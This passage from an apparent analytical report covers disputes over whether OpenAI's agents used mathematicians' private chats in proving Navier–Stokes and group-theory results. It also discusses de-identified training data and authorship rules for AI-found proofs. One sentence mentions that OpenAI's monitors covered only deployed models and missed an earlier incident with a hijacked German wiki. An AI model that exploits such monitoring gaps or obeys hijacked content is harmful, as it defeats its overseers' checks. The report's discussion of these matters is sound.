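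OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved version C, and with it version D.

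The rumour was wrong in most of its details. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace it, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from those days. None of the OpenAI staff who had spread it could name a source outside the company. Glazer later heard that in the original version Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", which would mean that the flow always stays smooth. If OpenAI's researchers heard that version, the rumour gave them a reason to try the problem but pointed them in the wrong direction.

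Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, thought instead that OpenAI had chosen its approach partly because of a rumoured strategy, though he called it unfair to suggest that the company had trained on the pair's chats. He doesn't explain the basis for either claim in his post. The original prompts could help settle the first, since they would show whether anybody steered the agents towards Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method.

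### The calls of 6 September

On 3 September, Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that he was probably the person behind the rumour and that he and Alpöge would soon post work in the area. The mathematician replied the same day, asked for details so the two sides could avoid competing, and offered computing resources. OpenAI's agents had already been running for two days, but the reply, as Buckmaster quotes it, didn't mention them.

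Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician twice on Sunday 6 September. OpenAI says it got in touch because it believed that Buckmaster and his collaborator had also solved Navier–Stokes, and it wanted to offer a joint announcement that recognised their priority. It then learned that they had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force.

In Buckmaster's account, OpenAI at first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement. He learned only during the call that a whole team had worked on it, that the model had tried easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt he had seen. When he asked when the work had begun, both sides eventually agreed that it was in the previous few days, after news of his progress had reached the company.

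He and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and he then asked whether the model had had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and writes that he "did not get an answer."

Buckmaster describes two offers. In one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result, and OpenAI would post its Navier–Stokes result the next day. In the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an internal OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Buckmaster declined both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. He says the answer was "Why would you ruin your career?"

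Bubeck replied on 8 September, in posts summarised in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He denied ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. The paper under discussion was a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and Bubeck thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to co-author it. He added that the pair had admitted to using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career, saying he had made it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press and had retracted it on the spot. His first message to Alpöge had promised the pair "all the academic accolades".

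The two accounts agree that OpenAI wanted Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. Alpöge hadn't produced that proof, so leaving him off the paper would not have denied him credit for his own work. But Buckmaster hadn't produced it either, or even seen it. If neither man had a claim to authorship, it is odd that OpenAI wanted to leave out only the one who worked for a competitor.

### What OpenAI ruled out

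Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers just before midnight on 7 September. In an accompanying statement, Buckmaster wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." He said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and didn't know what the model had done or whether it had used their data.

OpenAI published its proof the next day. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it said it could not rule out the unlikely possibility that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models.

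OpenAI admits that the rumour played a part but denies that staff read the drafts or that the agents retrieved them. At that point, it had left open whether the model was trained on them. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on isolated computers without live web access. Nothing public contradicts this, but outsiders have to take it on trust. TNW notes that OpenAI's monitors used to cover only deployed models, not models under evaluation, and that they had missed an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki.

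A day later, OpenAI went further. It told the New York Times it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months had influenced the system in any way, "including training" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*). This denial is substantial because those two months include the breakthrough of 15 August. But the pair had worked for about a year, and the statement doesn't cover the earlier drafts or mention Alpöge's prompts.

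The quoted statement also doesn't explain how OpenAI became certain overnight. Perhaps user data takes more than two months to reach a training run, or perhaps Buckmaster's account was exempt from training. OpenAI could probably say which without revealing anything about other users. TNW lists similar facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and the logs of OpenAI's agents.

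The proofs themselves also provide some evidence. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Even a close similarity would have an innocent explanation, because according to Quanta Magazine both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers were public.

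Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's blowup was a forced one, because he knew of almost nobody else trying that route. That was a good reason to ask questions, but the official problem allows a smooth force, and OpenAI says it gave each version to a group of agents. The unforced Euler proof also supports OpenAI. Bubeck told reporters that the model had found it by a totally different method from the pair's, and the result is in one respect stronger because it needs no force. A model that could prove this may well have been able to do the rest from published work.

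The drafts could still have helped a little, but they aren't needed to explain the proof. The rumour probably mattered more, because without it OpenAI might not have spent millions of dollars on the problem that week, and the pair could have taken the time they wanted to write up their results.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's claim to credit doesn't depend on anyone's unpublished conversations. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. OpenAI's account of how its agents found the proof doesn't mention them. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves" but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

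### Thom's two questions

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, had asked OpenAI about his own conversations a month earlier. OpenAI's proof on non-sofic groups relied on two theorems, one of which Thom had proved with Gábor Kun. He and a colleague had spent months discussing extensions of his work with Kun with ChatGPT. After OpenAI announced the proof on 1 August, he emailed Bubeck and Mark Sellke to ask whether those chats had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process".

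Sellke answered this point in one sentence: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom posted the answer on Mathstodon in September, after reading what OpenAI had said about Navier–Stokes. *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, on the blog The CyberSec Guru, quotes Thom's posts at length. It gets Alpöge's first name wrong, so it is more useful for the quotations than for its own reporting.

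Thom objected that he had asked two questions and the answer seemed to address only one. OpenAI could fairly easily know that its model had not opened his chats while it worked. Someone would have had to check to know that nothing from them had entered the training data, and Sellke didn't mention a check. When Buckmaster's data came up a few weeks later, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out an indirect contribution. Thom concluded that the answer he had received was "plainly dishonest".

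That is harsher than the evidence supports. Sellke may have checked and not said so, or may have taken the question to be about access. But Thom is right that the answer was incomplete, because it was a flat denial, without reasons, about records that only OpenAI can inspect. He wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for the denial.

The Verge's *Mathematicians want proof OpenAI didn’t use their work* brought the posts to a wider audience. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, adds that OpenAI did not respond promptly to The Verge's request for comment.

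Thom hasn't claimed to have proof. Apart from the answer itself, his main reason for suspicion is that OpenAI's model took the same approach as he and Kun had. This surprised him because most specialists thought methods from quantum games were more promising. It is fairly weak evidence, since his theorem with Kun was in print and a model that can try many approaches has less need to follow the one experts favour.

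Coincidences like his are also bound to happen. Suppose only ten people in the world are working on a problem, and each has a one in five chance of discussing it with ChatGPT. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In August OpenAI was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. By October, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had tried a model on about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. For many of those problems, someone will have a ChatGPT conversation on the same subject.

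Thom could compare his transcripts with OpenAI's proof. The new step in the proof was a larger group that forces the expanders to match up in size, and one subject he had discussed with ChatGPT was what he called the expander matching problem. If his chats contain that step, or most of it, he has a much stronger reason to demand an explanation. If they contain only failed attempts, training on them might have given the model practice but not the answer. Buckmaster and Alpöge can make the same comparison now that OpenAI has published its Navier–Stokes proof.

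### Removing the name but keeping the idea

De-identification protects privacy. When a hospital removes a patient's name from an X-ray before sharing it with researchers, she loses nothing, because she never wanted credit for the image. A mathematician who types an unpublished lemma into a chat may not need her name hidden, but she minds very much if people use the lemma without knowing it is hers.

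Thom wrote that removing a name "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea". De-identification may even hurt the person who had the idea, because others can't cite her without her name. It may not protect her privacy well either, since a specialist in a small field can often tell whose idea it is from the idea alone.

OpenAI's phrase "de-identified data derived from their usage" is also vague. It could mean whole drafts with the names removed, or just a count of how often users liked an answer. Nobody would owe Buckmaster a citation for a count, since it contains no mathematics, but a draft might contain the central idea of a paper. Until OpenAI says which it meant, readers can't tell how much it conceded.

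De-identification also makes an audit harder, but not impossible. A user could give the developer her transcripts and have it search its training data for matching passages, since the text would match even without her name. The search would miss ideas that someone had summarised or turned into exercises, but it would answer part of Thom's question without anyone reading other people's chats.

### What the terms allow

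All five developers in Christakis's study train on consumer chats by default. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that in 2025 Anthropic began training on conversations with Claude unless the user opts out.

Christakis found that, with at least two of the five services, one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button silently overrides, for the entire conversation, the user's choice to opt out of training. A mathematician who clicks thumbs-up because the model has understood her lemma may therefore allow the developer to train on it. Another service keeps chats for five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days otherwise. Developers generally don't train on temporary chats, though they still keep them for a short time. Christakis relied on what developers publish and did not audit their practices.

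Business customers usually get better terms. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. The terms for Codex depend on the account used. OpenAI's instructions for individual users cover both Codex tasks and ChatGPT conversations, and an opt-out applies only to new tasks and conversations. Thom turned training off on 29 June, which did not affect his earlier chats. Buckmaster paid OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but that doesn't show which terms applied to him.

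Terms also apply to each account separately, but research often has several authors. If one opts out and another pastes the same draft into a personal account with the default settings, the developer may still train on it. Advice on MIT's mathematics website is to check the platform's data settings before uploading anything and to get the owner's permission before uploading non-public material, though few co-authors have probably asked each other for permission.

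Even someone who reads the terms may not learn much from them. Willison complains that he doesn't know what developers mean when they say they use data to "improve model performance". He used to wonder whether a model might repeat one of his passwords to a stranger. Now he wonders whether a researcher who uses ChatGPT to solve part of a Millennium Prize problem might help somebody else finish it first.

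### Whether consent to training is consent to competition

A developer can say that its users agreed to public terms, could turn off training, and got a useful service in return. It can also say that developers train on published papers without asking each author, and that they could hardly publish anything if they had to credit everyone whose chats might have improved a model.

These are reasonable arguments about training in general, but they assume that users knew what they were agreeing to. Christakis cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with a chatbot. People evidently share things they would not want others to use freely. A user who leaves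 on the ChatGPT setting "Improve the model for everyone" may reasonably expect better answers for other people, but she is less likely to expect the company to try to prove her theorem before she does.

As with ghostwriting, permission to use an idea is different from permission to present it without its source. If a developer knew that a decisive idea had come from a user's chat, a clause allowing training on chats would not make the idea the developer's own. The clause might leave the user with no legal complaint, but if the developer didn't credit the user, other mathematicians would still be wrong about where the idea came from.

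Journal referees are in a similar position. A referee becomes a better mathematician by reading hundreds of unpublished manuscripts, and no author objects. But if he reads that someone is close to proving a famous theorem and secretly tries to prove it first, he has abused her trust, even if he never copies a line. Learning from all the manuscripts together is like ordinary training. Trying to beat one author to her theorem is like a company learning what a customer is working on and then putting 10,000 agents on the same problem.

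OpenAI's conduct falls somewhere between the two. By its own account, it started in response to a rumour and didn't know whom the rumour was about. By 3 September one of its mathematicians had Buckmaster's email, and the agents kept working for two more days. OpenAI later offered the pair priority, which a dishonest referee would not do. But it could have told Buckmaster about the agents when he wrote, and he would have known he was in a race while he still had time to publish first.

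Axios asks whether the labs are competing with their own customers. In mathematics, OpenAI plainly is, because it sells models to people who work on open problems and also uses better models to solve such problems itself. Joseph Perla, who runs a software company, told Axios that all the labs read chats and copy ideas "every day". He offered no evidence, and nothing in either dispute shows that anyone at OpenAI did so. But even researchers who don't believe him may start keeping their best ideas out of their chats, and they would then lose help that many of them value.

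### What has changed since September

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it was working with an independent group of mathematicians. The group, known as AGMAI, has nine members, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The members are unpaid, will publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models matter to mathematics.

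The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new results. Its stated purpose includes how companies deal with mathematicians, so it could take up private chats. But it cannot make decisions for any company, and it hasn't said it will inspect anyone's training data.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published an outside audit, a check of Thom's or Buckmaster's account, or a definition of "de-identified data derived from usage".

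Christakis has proposed a remedy that would not require finding out what happened in the past. Under his "Sealed Mode", developers could not use chats for training or advertising, and would have to delete them on a strict schedule and protect them with encryption as well as promises. He had conversations about health in mind, but the mode would also suit an unpublished proof. If a developer offered it and later solved a problem that a researcher had discussed in a sealed chat, the developer could point to the system's design when she asked whether it had used her drafts.

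## Who answers for missing credit: authors, developers and journals

A developer that never looked at a researcher's drafts can still fail to cite her published work in a paper, and so can a customer who uses the developer's model. Giving credit is harder for the customer, who can't see what the model learned from, yet under the rules of academic publishing the customer has nearly all of the duty to do so.

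### The rule that only people answer for a paper

Most journals take their rule on AI authorship from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers on misconduct. COPE (2023) says an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the submitted work and, since it isn't a legal entity, can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The human authors therefore answer for the whole paper, including any part that a tool produced, and are "liable for any breach of publication ethics". If using the hypothetical Smith's idea without crediting her is a breach, an author who got the idea from a model is still liable. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted the COPE statement, which the society reprints in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

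The legal reasons for not accepting an AI system as an author wouldn't stop a journal from accepting OpenAI as one, because a company is a legal entity that can own copyright and sign licences.

ACM does not accept non-human authors. Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, quotes its criteria in full in *Quick clarification on authorship*. An author must be an identifiable human being, have made a substantial intellectual contribution to some part of the work, and take full responsibility for all of it. ACM allows pen names but wants accurate contact details so that it can hold every named author to account. SIGCHI, the ACM group for research on human–computer interaction, explains in *ACM Publications Policy* that the criteria exclude non-human authors, such as a "sentient landscape", and communities that want to sign as a collective.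 ACM's 2026 policy, quoted by SIGCSE TS, holds the named authors accountable for any problematic content "regardless of the source". ACM may reject the paper, or retract it if the problem is found after publication. Medical journals have a similar rule. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA journals reaffirmed in August that authors answer for the accuracy of everything they submit.

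COPE and ACM mainly want someone they can hold accountable. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also addresses who deserves credit. It reserves credit for humans because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". This reason would still apply if the law allowed software to sign contracts. The Declaration also makes human authors solely responsible for a paper's correctness and for the completeness and accuracy of its citations. An author who signed the Declaration and then published a model's proof without crediting Smith couldn't defend the omission by saying she had only promised that the proof was correct.

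### A paper signed by a company

Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this, in a paper that lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

When a post on the Computational Complexity blog named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. One commenter added that, according to the paper, AI had even written the prompt. Another thought OpenAI had left out the names as a marketing trick before selling shares to the public.

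OpenAI turned this into a general position when it announced its ten results in August. It wrote that people who signed a proof that came wholly from an AI "would misrepresent" what the system had done and what human intellectual work is. Its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. The company took responsibility for their correctness but attributed the mathematical arguments to the system.

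Gowers doesn't think any human should get credit for solving the unit-distance problem, though he praises the people who explained the proof and notes that the model used some difficult human mathematics. Thomas Hales, known for proving Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing with the help of computers, told Harris much the same at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Harris describes both men as believing that an AI is the legitimate author. Gowers's own post on the Declaration is more cautious, since a proof for which no human should get credit might have no author at all.

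OpenAI names the company and not the model as author, which complies with COPE's ban on listing AI tools. This doesn't meet ACM's criteria, and Harris points out that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal. If its staff only wrote prompts, tidied manuscripts and ran Lean, it is doubtful that any of them made a substantial intellectual contribution. In that case, nobody would qualify as an author under ACM's criteria, even if the paper were correct and important. Fortnow suggests listing everyone who worked on the model, with a corresponding author to handle legal questions. But most of them would have helped to build the model without studying the proof, so they could hardly take full responsibility for it.

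### Authorship as a convention

In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Harris replies to Gowers and Hales that no argument can settle who counts as an author, because authorship is a social convention. He takes examples from the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, and that the engineers would join them on the first paper. It published this policy several years before it had measured anything. In 1994 a collaboration at Fermilab required its authors to put in twelve hours a week. The physicists chose a rule that suited the way they wanted to work together, and nobody could have deduced the number twelve from the meaning of the word "author". Harris thinks mathematicians will have to make the same kind of choice, which he calls political.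 He belonged to the working group that wrote the Declaration and fully supports keeping authorship human.

He also has two arguments of his own, though he regards them as beside the point. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author, because they didn't intend to be. And courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the poisonous gas leak from a Union Carbide tank in Bhopal, but nobody suggested that the tank was responsible.

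The blocks are a poor analogy for a model that works on a problem for hours, discards failed attempts and returns a proof to whoever asked for it. People disagree about whether that amounts to an intention, but it is certainly not an accident. The Bhopal example is better, though Harris doesn't draw out one of its consequences. Because nobody could blame the tank, the courts had to look at the people and companies who built and ran it. By the same reasoning, if a model passes on Smith's idea without her name, we should look at its developer as well as the author who used it.

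Harris is right that a community can choose what its author lines mean, but that choice doesn't change who found a proof. If mathematicians decide that only humans may sign papers, readers will still assume that the people who signed a paper found its results, unless the paper tells them otherwise. So the convention is harmless only if authors also disclose what the model did, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did on their first page. Disclosure would also remove most of OpenAI's objection, which was to claiming human authorship of something no human had thought of.

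### Whether credit and blame belong together

One of the Declaration's authors complained to Harris that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to take all the responsibility and no credit. Declining credit for work you didn't do is honest, but OpenAI still gets some credit because the results advertise its model. The responsibility it accepted was also fairly easy to take on, since Lean had already checked the proofs. Responsibility for missing citations would have been harder to accept. However, an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

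A commenter on Harris's post argues that whoever gets credit for a publication's strengths should also take the blame for its faults. The commenter reasons that holding someone accountable makes sense only if it can make a difference to them, which it can't for software, so a company that wants credit for what its software produces should also accept liability. Miller, whose 2016 paper OpenAI had left out of its sphere-packing proof, similarly says that for an academic, the recognition for a result and the embarrassment over plagiarised details "come together as a package".

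Another commenter wants to separate credit from responsibility. He would let authors list an AI as a co-author without making it responsible for anything, since ACM already makes every human author answer for the whole paper. ACM's policy gives him some support, because it allows someone who died before publication to be a co-author, with the estate's permission, even though that person can't answer for the paper either. But the dead author met the criteria and accepted responsibility while alive, which an AI never does. Readers would also learn more from a statement of what the model did than from its name in the author line.

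Those who argue that credit and blame belong together are right that whoever takes credit for a result should take the blame for what is wrong with it. Otherwise, authors will have little reason to look for Smith. But it doesn't follow that whoever takes the blame has earned the credit. An author who checks a model's proof and vouches for every line has earned our trust, but she didn't discover the proof.

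### What developers owe when they publish results themselves

Francesco Fournier-Facio, who criticised the announcement of the non-sofic group, told Scientific American that OpenAI is now a full participant in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. The Leiden Declaration sets the same standards as a minimum for any collaboration between mathematicians and industry. The most important of these standards for missing credit is to look for earlier work before publishing.

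OpenAI took its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions to five outside experts, who had neither expected nor asked for it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* on 25 November that they had checked the first submission. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but they also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

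The statement doesn't identify the earlier work or explain what is missing, so outsiders can't judge how serious the omission is. It is still better evidence than most complaints about credit. OpenAI approached the committee itself, and the committee confirmed the mathematics and had no obvious reason to embarrass the company. Almost four months before the finding, OpenAI had also dealt with complaints about its ten August results, so it had been warned that its papers could leave out sources.

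A computer check doesn't help find missing credit. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Olga Holtz wrote that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres, *No. 025*, 2026). Somebody has to read the proof and recognise whose ideas it uses. That work may now cost more than finding the proof did. The tokens for OpenAI's August results cost about $200 a problem, and a specialist's day would probably cost more. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. About 45% came with Lean code, and three of the others have already been retracted because of a sign error. At one day per paper, checking all 722 for missing sources would take one specialist about three working years.

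OpenAI could surely afford to pay for this search, since it spent millions on Navier–Stokes alone. If it doesn't, specialists like Miller do the work unpaid, or nobody does it. A developer could reply that authors have always added missing references after colleagues write in, and that a true theorem with an incomplete bibliography is better than no theorem. That is reasonable for one preprint, but a small field can't read dozens of new papers at once and write to the author about each one.

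#### Holding results back

Douglas and colleagues saw the faults they found as a good reason to hold such material for a short, fixed period, so that it can be published with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. A hold could help Smith, because newspapers report a breakthrough once, when it comes out, and rarely go back to correct the credit. It could also hurt her, because while only five people can read a proof, she can't check it for her own idea and has to hope that one of them recognises it.

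Many people had criticised the committee for withholding the proof while checking it. The members still think a check before release is valuable, but they now accept that whoever applies such a policy shouldn't also set it, and they would like a professional society to hold the discussion. Until that happens, they won't delay any releases. They released the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they already knew of. They also plan to recruit experts to help them keep reviewing whether the proofs they receive attribute credit fairly. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues had described their work as mainly checking that the Lean proof used the standard definitions, so credit seems to have become a larger part of the job.

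#### Announcements, and someone to write to

Developers are also responsible for what they tell the public. The Declaration warns that press releases tend to overstate what automated tools did and to undervalue the human work behind them. Gowers is less worried, because whenever a company exaggerates, plenty of people correct it in public. They did so in August, and according to Scientific American, OpenAI then made the wording of its announcement more accurate. But the mathematicians who objected had to spend their own time correcting it, and many people who read the first version will never have seen the second.

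OpenAI can be more generous with credit when it chooses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI credits Buckmaster and Alpöge's concurrent work on its page about the result.

Clear write-ups matter too, because specialists can only recognise an idea if they can find it. Yuen says he is normally suspicious of papers that bury their new ideas, and wonders what the authors are trying to hide. He attributed the buried ideas in OpenAI's proof about entangled games to ChatGPT's usual style, and wished the company had used a few more prompts to improve the text.

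Miller asks where a corporation's responsibility ends and that of its individual experts begins, and mentions that chemical engineering has faced the same question. Because the author line lists only "OpenAI", no mathematician's reputation suffers if a citation is missing, and Miller had nobody to write to. The simplest remedy is probably to name, for each result, an employee who has checked the sources and will answer letters about them. That person needn't claim to have found the proof, but would need to be free to contradict the press office. The Declaration asks companies to let employees speak openly about corporate policies and priorities.

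### What developers owe the users of a released model

When a customer writes the paper, the developer can't check its references and usually doesn't know it exists, so the developer's duty applies to how the model behaves instead. After producing a lemma, the model could search for the closest published argument and show the user the result. If the search finds nothing, the model should report that without calling the lemma new.

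Demanding a source for every step would be a mistake, because often nobody can trace an idea that comes from a model's parameters, and a model that had to name somebody would sometimes name the wrong person. A false credit is worse than a missing one because people will stop looking for the real source. Users mostly need to know which of three things happened: the model took the step from a document it can show, it identified the step as known but couldn't name the source, or it can't provide any information about where the step came from. Current models may not be able to distinguish these cases reliably, in which case the developer should say so.

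The developer could also measure how well its model finds sources. It could take a few thousand arguments from published papers, describe them without names, and count how often the model finds the right paper. It would need separate figures for famous problems and obscure lemmas. Without such figures, a user can't tell how strongly a failed search suggests that no source exists.

Gowers thinks models may become better at revealing their sources. He also doubts that authors lose any right when a developer trains a model on their articles, since nobody objects if a human mathematician learns from them. That is a good argument for letting models learn from published papers, but it doesn't excuse the failure to credit them. We let people learn from our work on the understanding that they will cite it when they use it. A developer that relies on the comparison with a human reader should accept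 the same condition, as far as the technology allows.

### Blame and the duty to correct

Suppose an author searches diligently for the source of a model's trick, finds nothing and publishes with a note about the model. A year later, somebody recognises the trick from Smith's paper. Under the rules of COPE and ACM, the author is responsible for the omission, but it would be harsh to say she did wrong.

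The rules are easier to accept if responsibility doesn't always mean blame. Someone who takes the wrong coat home from a restaurant by mistake hasn't stolen it, but he still has to return it. If he keeps it after the owner calls him, he is behaving like a thief. Similarly, an author who searched properly is not to blame for missing Smith, but she has to correct the paper because it is hers. If she learns about Smith and does nothing, she is knowingly leaving Smith out. The American rules require at least recklessness, so the case could depend on when she found out.

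A researcher may need to search more thoroughly for earlier sources of a model's idea than of her own. When she thinks of an idea herself, she has some reason to believe she didn't copy it, although people do forget where they read things. She has no such reason when the idea comes from a model. More searching helps, but with diminishing returns. If a model, a database and a specialist would each find an existing source half the time, and they fail independently, all three will miss one source in eight. In practice they miss more, because a paper with unusual terminology is hard for all of them to find.

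Developers also have a duty to correct missing credit. An author can correct one paper, but the model may be giving the same trick, without Smith's name, to hundreds of other people. Developers could let researchers report such cases and have the model check those reports before it answers. A developer that knows Smith is owed credit and changes nothing is much like the man with the coat.

### What co-authors, supervisors, referees and journals can catch

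A co-author is often the only other person who could know that a model was involved. If Anna and Ben write a paper and Ben pastes in a lemma from ChatGPT without telling her, ACM still holds Anna responsible for the lemma. She isn't to blame if Ben lied to her. But if he sends a polished proof an hour after admitting he was stuck, she ought to ask him how he found it. Mathematicians have rarely asked each other this, because they treat the ideas in a joint paper as common property. The question is now worth asking about every important step before submission, and a one-sentence email is enough of an answer.

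A supervisor has an even better chance of noticing missing credit. She knows roughly what her student can do, can ask him to explain the lemma at the blackboard, and has usually read more of the older literature than he has. By custom, many advisors in mathematics don't coauthor their students' papers, so she may have no formal responsibility for what he publishes. But she is responsible for her letter of recommendation, and if she praises his originality without having asked where the ideas came from, the hiring committee can fairly complain about both of them.

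Reviewers can catch references that don't exist, which SIGCSE TS treats as grounds for rejecting a paper without review. The conference doesn't expect them to check every reference, but asks them to consider checking some. An omitted reference is much harder to notice, because the reviewer would have to know Smith's paper already. He also can't search for it in the most obvious way, since the conference forbids reviewers to give submissions to language models or plagiarism detectors. That rule protects the author's unpublished work, but it also means she can use search tools that the reviewer can't, which is another reason to expect her to do the search.

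Journal editors also receive more AI proofs than they can vet, Scientific American reports. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, says AI can be extremely useful but that this is "getting small compared to the huge mess around it". Editors can't be expected to trace every lemma, but they can ask authors how they looked for earlier work, choose at least one referee who knows the older literature, and publish corrections quickly where readers of the original paper will see them. The Declaration suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments a tool produced. A referee who reads such a description is more likely to recognise a borrowed idea than one who has to find it in a forty-page paper.

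Editors also have to decide what to do when Smith's earlier work is discovered after publication. ACM may retract the paper, which seems right if the author hid what she knew. If she honestly missed Smith's work, retraction would be excessive, because the theorem is still true and a correction would serve Smith better.

### Who answers in each of the four cases

The table sets out a division of responsibility that follows from these arguments. The middle column covers cases where someone outside the developer used a released model, and the right-hand column covers cases where the developer publishes what its internal model produced.

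| Case | Released model, outside author | Internal model, developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The named paper | The author reads the paper and cites it. | The developer's staff read the paper and cite it. |
| The hidden paper | The author searches, admits that the origin is unknown, and corrects the paper if Smith turns up. The developer answers for how well the model names sources or admits that it can't. | The developer answers for the search, the correction and the model. |
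| The new trick | The author reports that the model supplied it. | The developer reports this too, and credits the people whose work led up to it. |
| The whole proof | The author states on the first page that the model found it, and answers for its correctness and its citations. | The developer states this too, and names a person who answers for both. |

Nobody seriously disputes that the named paper should be cited. People disagree most about the hidden paper. Earp and colleagues think that often nobody is to blame, Hosseini and Resnik blame users who don't check, and the Declaration makes human authors exclusively responsible for citations. Separating blame from the duty to correct resolves part of this disagreement, since Earp and colleagues could accept that a blameless author must still add Smith's name. The Declaration's position is harder to defend for a released model, because it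 gives the developer no responsibility for the citations even though only the developer can improve the model.

Blame for missing credit is hard to assign largely because the user can't see the training data and the developer doesn't see the manuscript. When a company uses its own internal model for research, it has the data, the transcript and the manuscript, as well as the money to hire specialists. It may still innocently miss an obscure paper, but it can't claim that anyone else was better placed to find it.

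Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper on 3SUM falls between the two columns because they wrote up what Anthropic's internal model had found. They took full responsibility, which is fair for anything an expert could find in the literature. But they couldn't be expected to know what was in Anthropic's training data, so Anthropic should answer any questions about it. Fortnow's release rule, which treats a model as a tool once its developer releases it, doesn't help here because the model was still internal.

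The main disagreement about the new trick is how much credit the author keeps. Guo would subtract whatever a standard tool could have done, while others would let the author keep some credit for recognising a good idea among bad ones. They all agree that the author should disclose a substantial contribution from the model.

There is still no agreement on who should be listed as the author when a model finds a whole proof. ACM and the Declaration call for a human, OpenAI lists itself, and Hales would accept the model. A paper could satisfy most of them by naming a person who vouches for the proof and stating beside the name that a model found it. Harris would get a human who answers for the paper, and OpenAI would not have to pretend that that person had the ideas. ACM would first have to relax its requirement that every author make a substantial intellectual contribution, or decide that understanding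 and checking a long proof counts as one.
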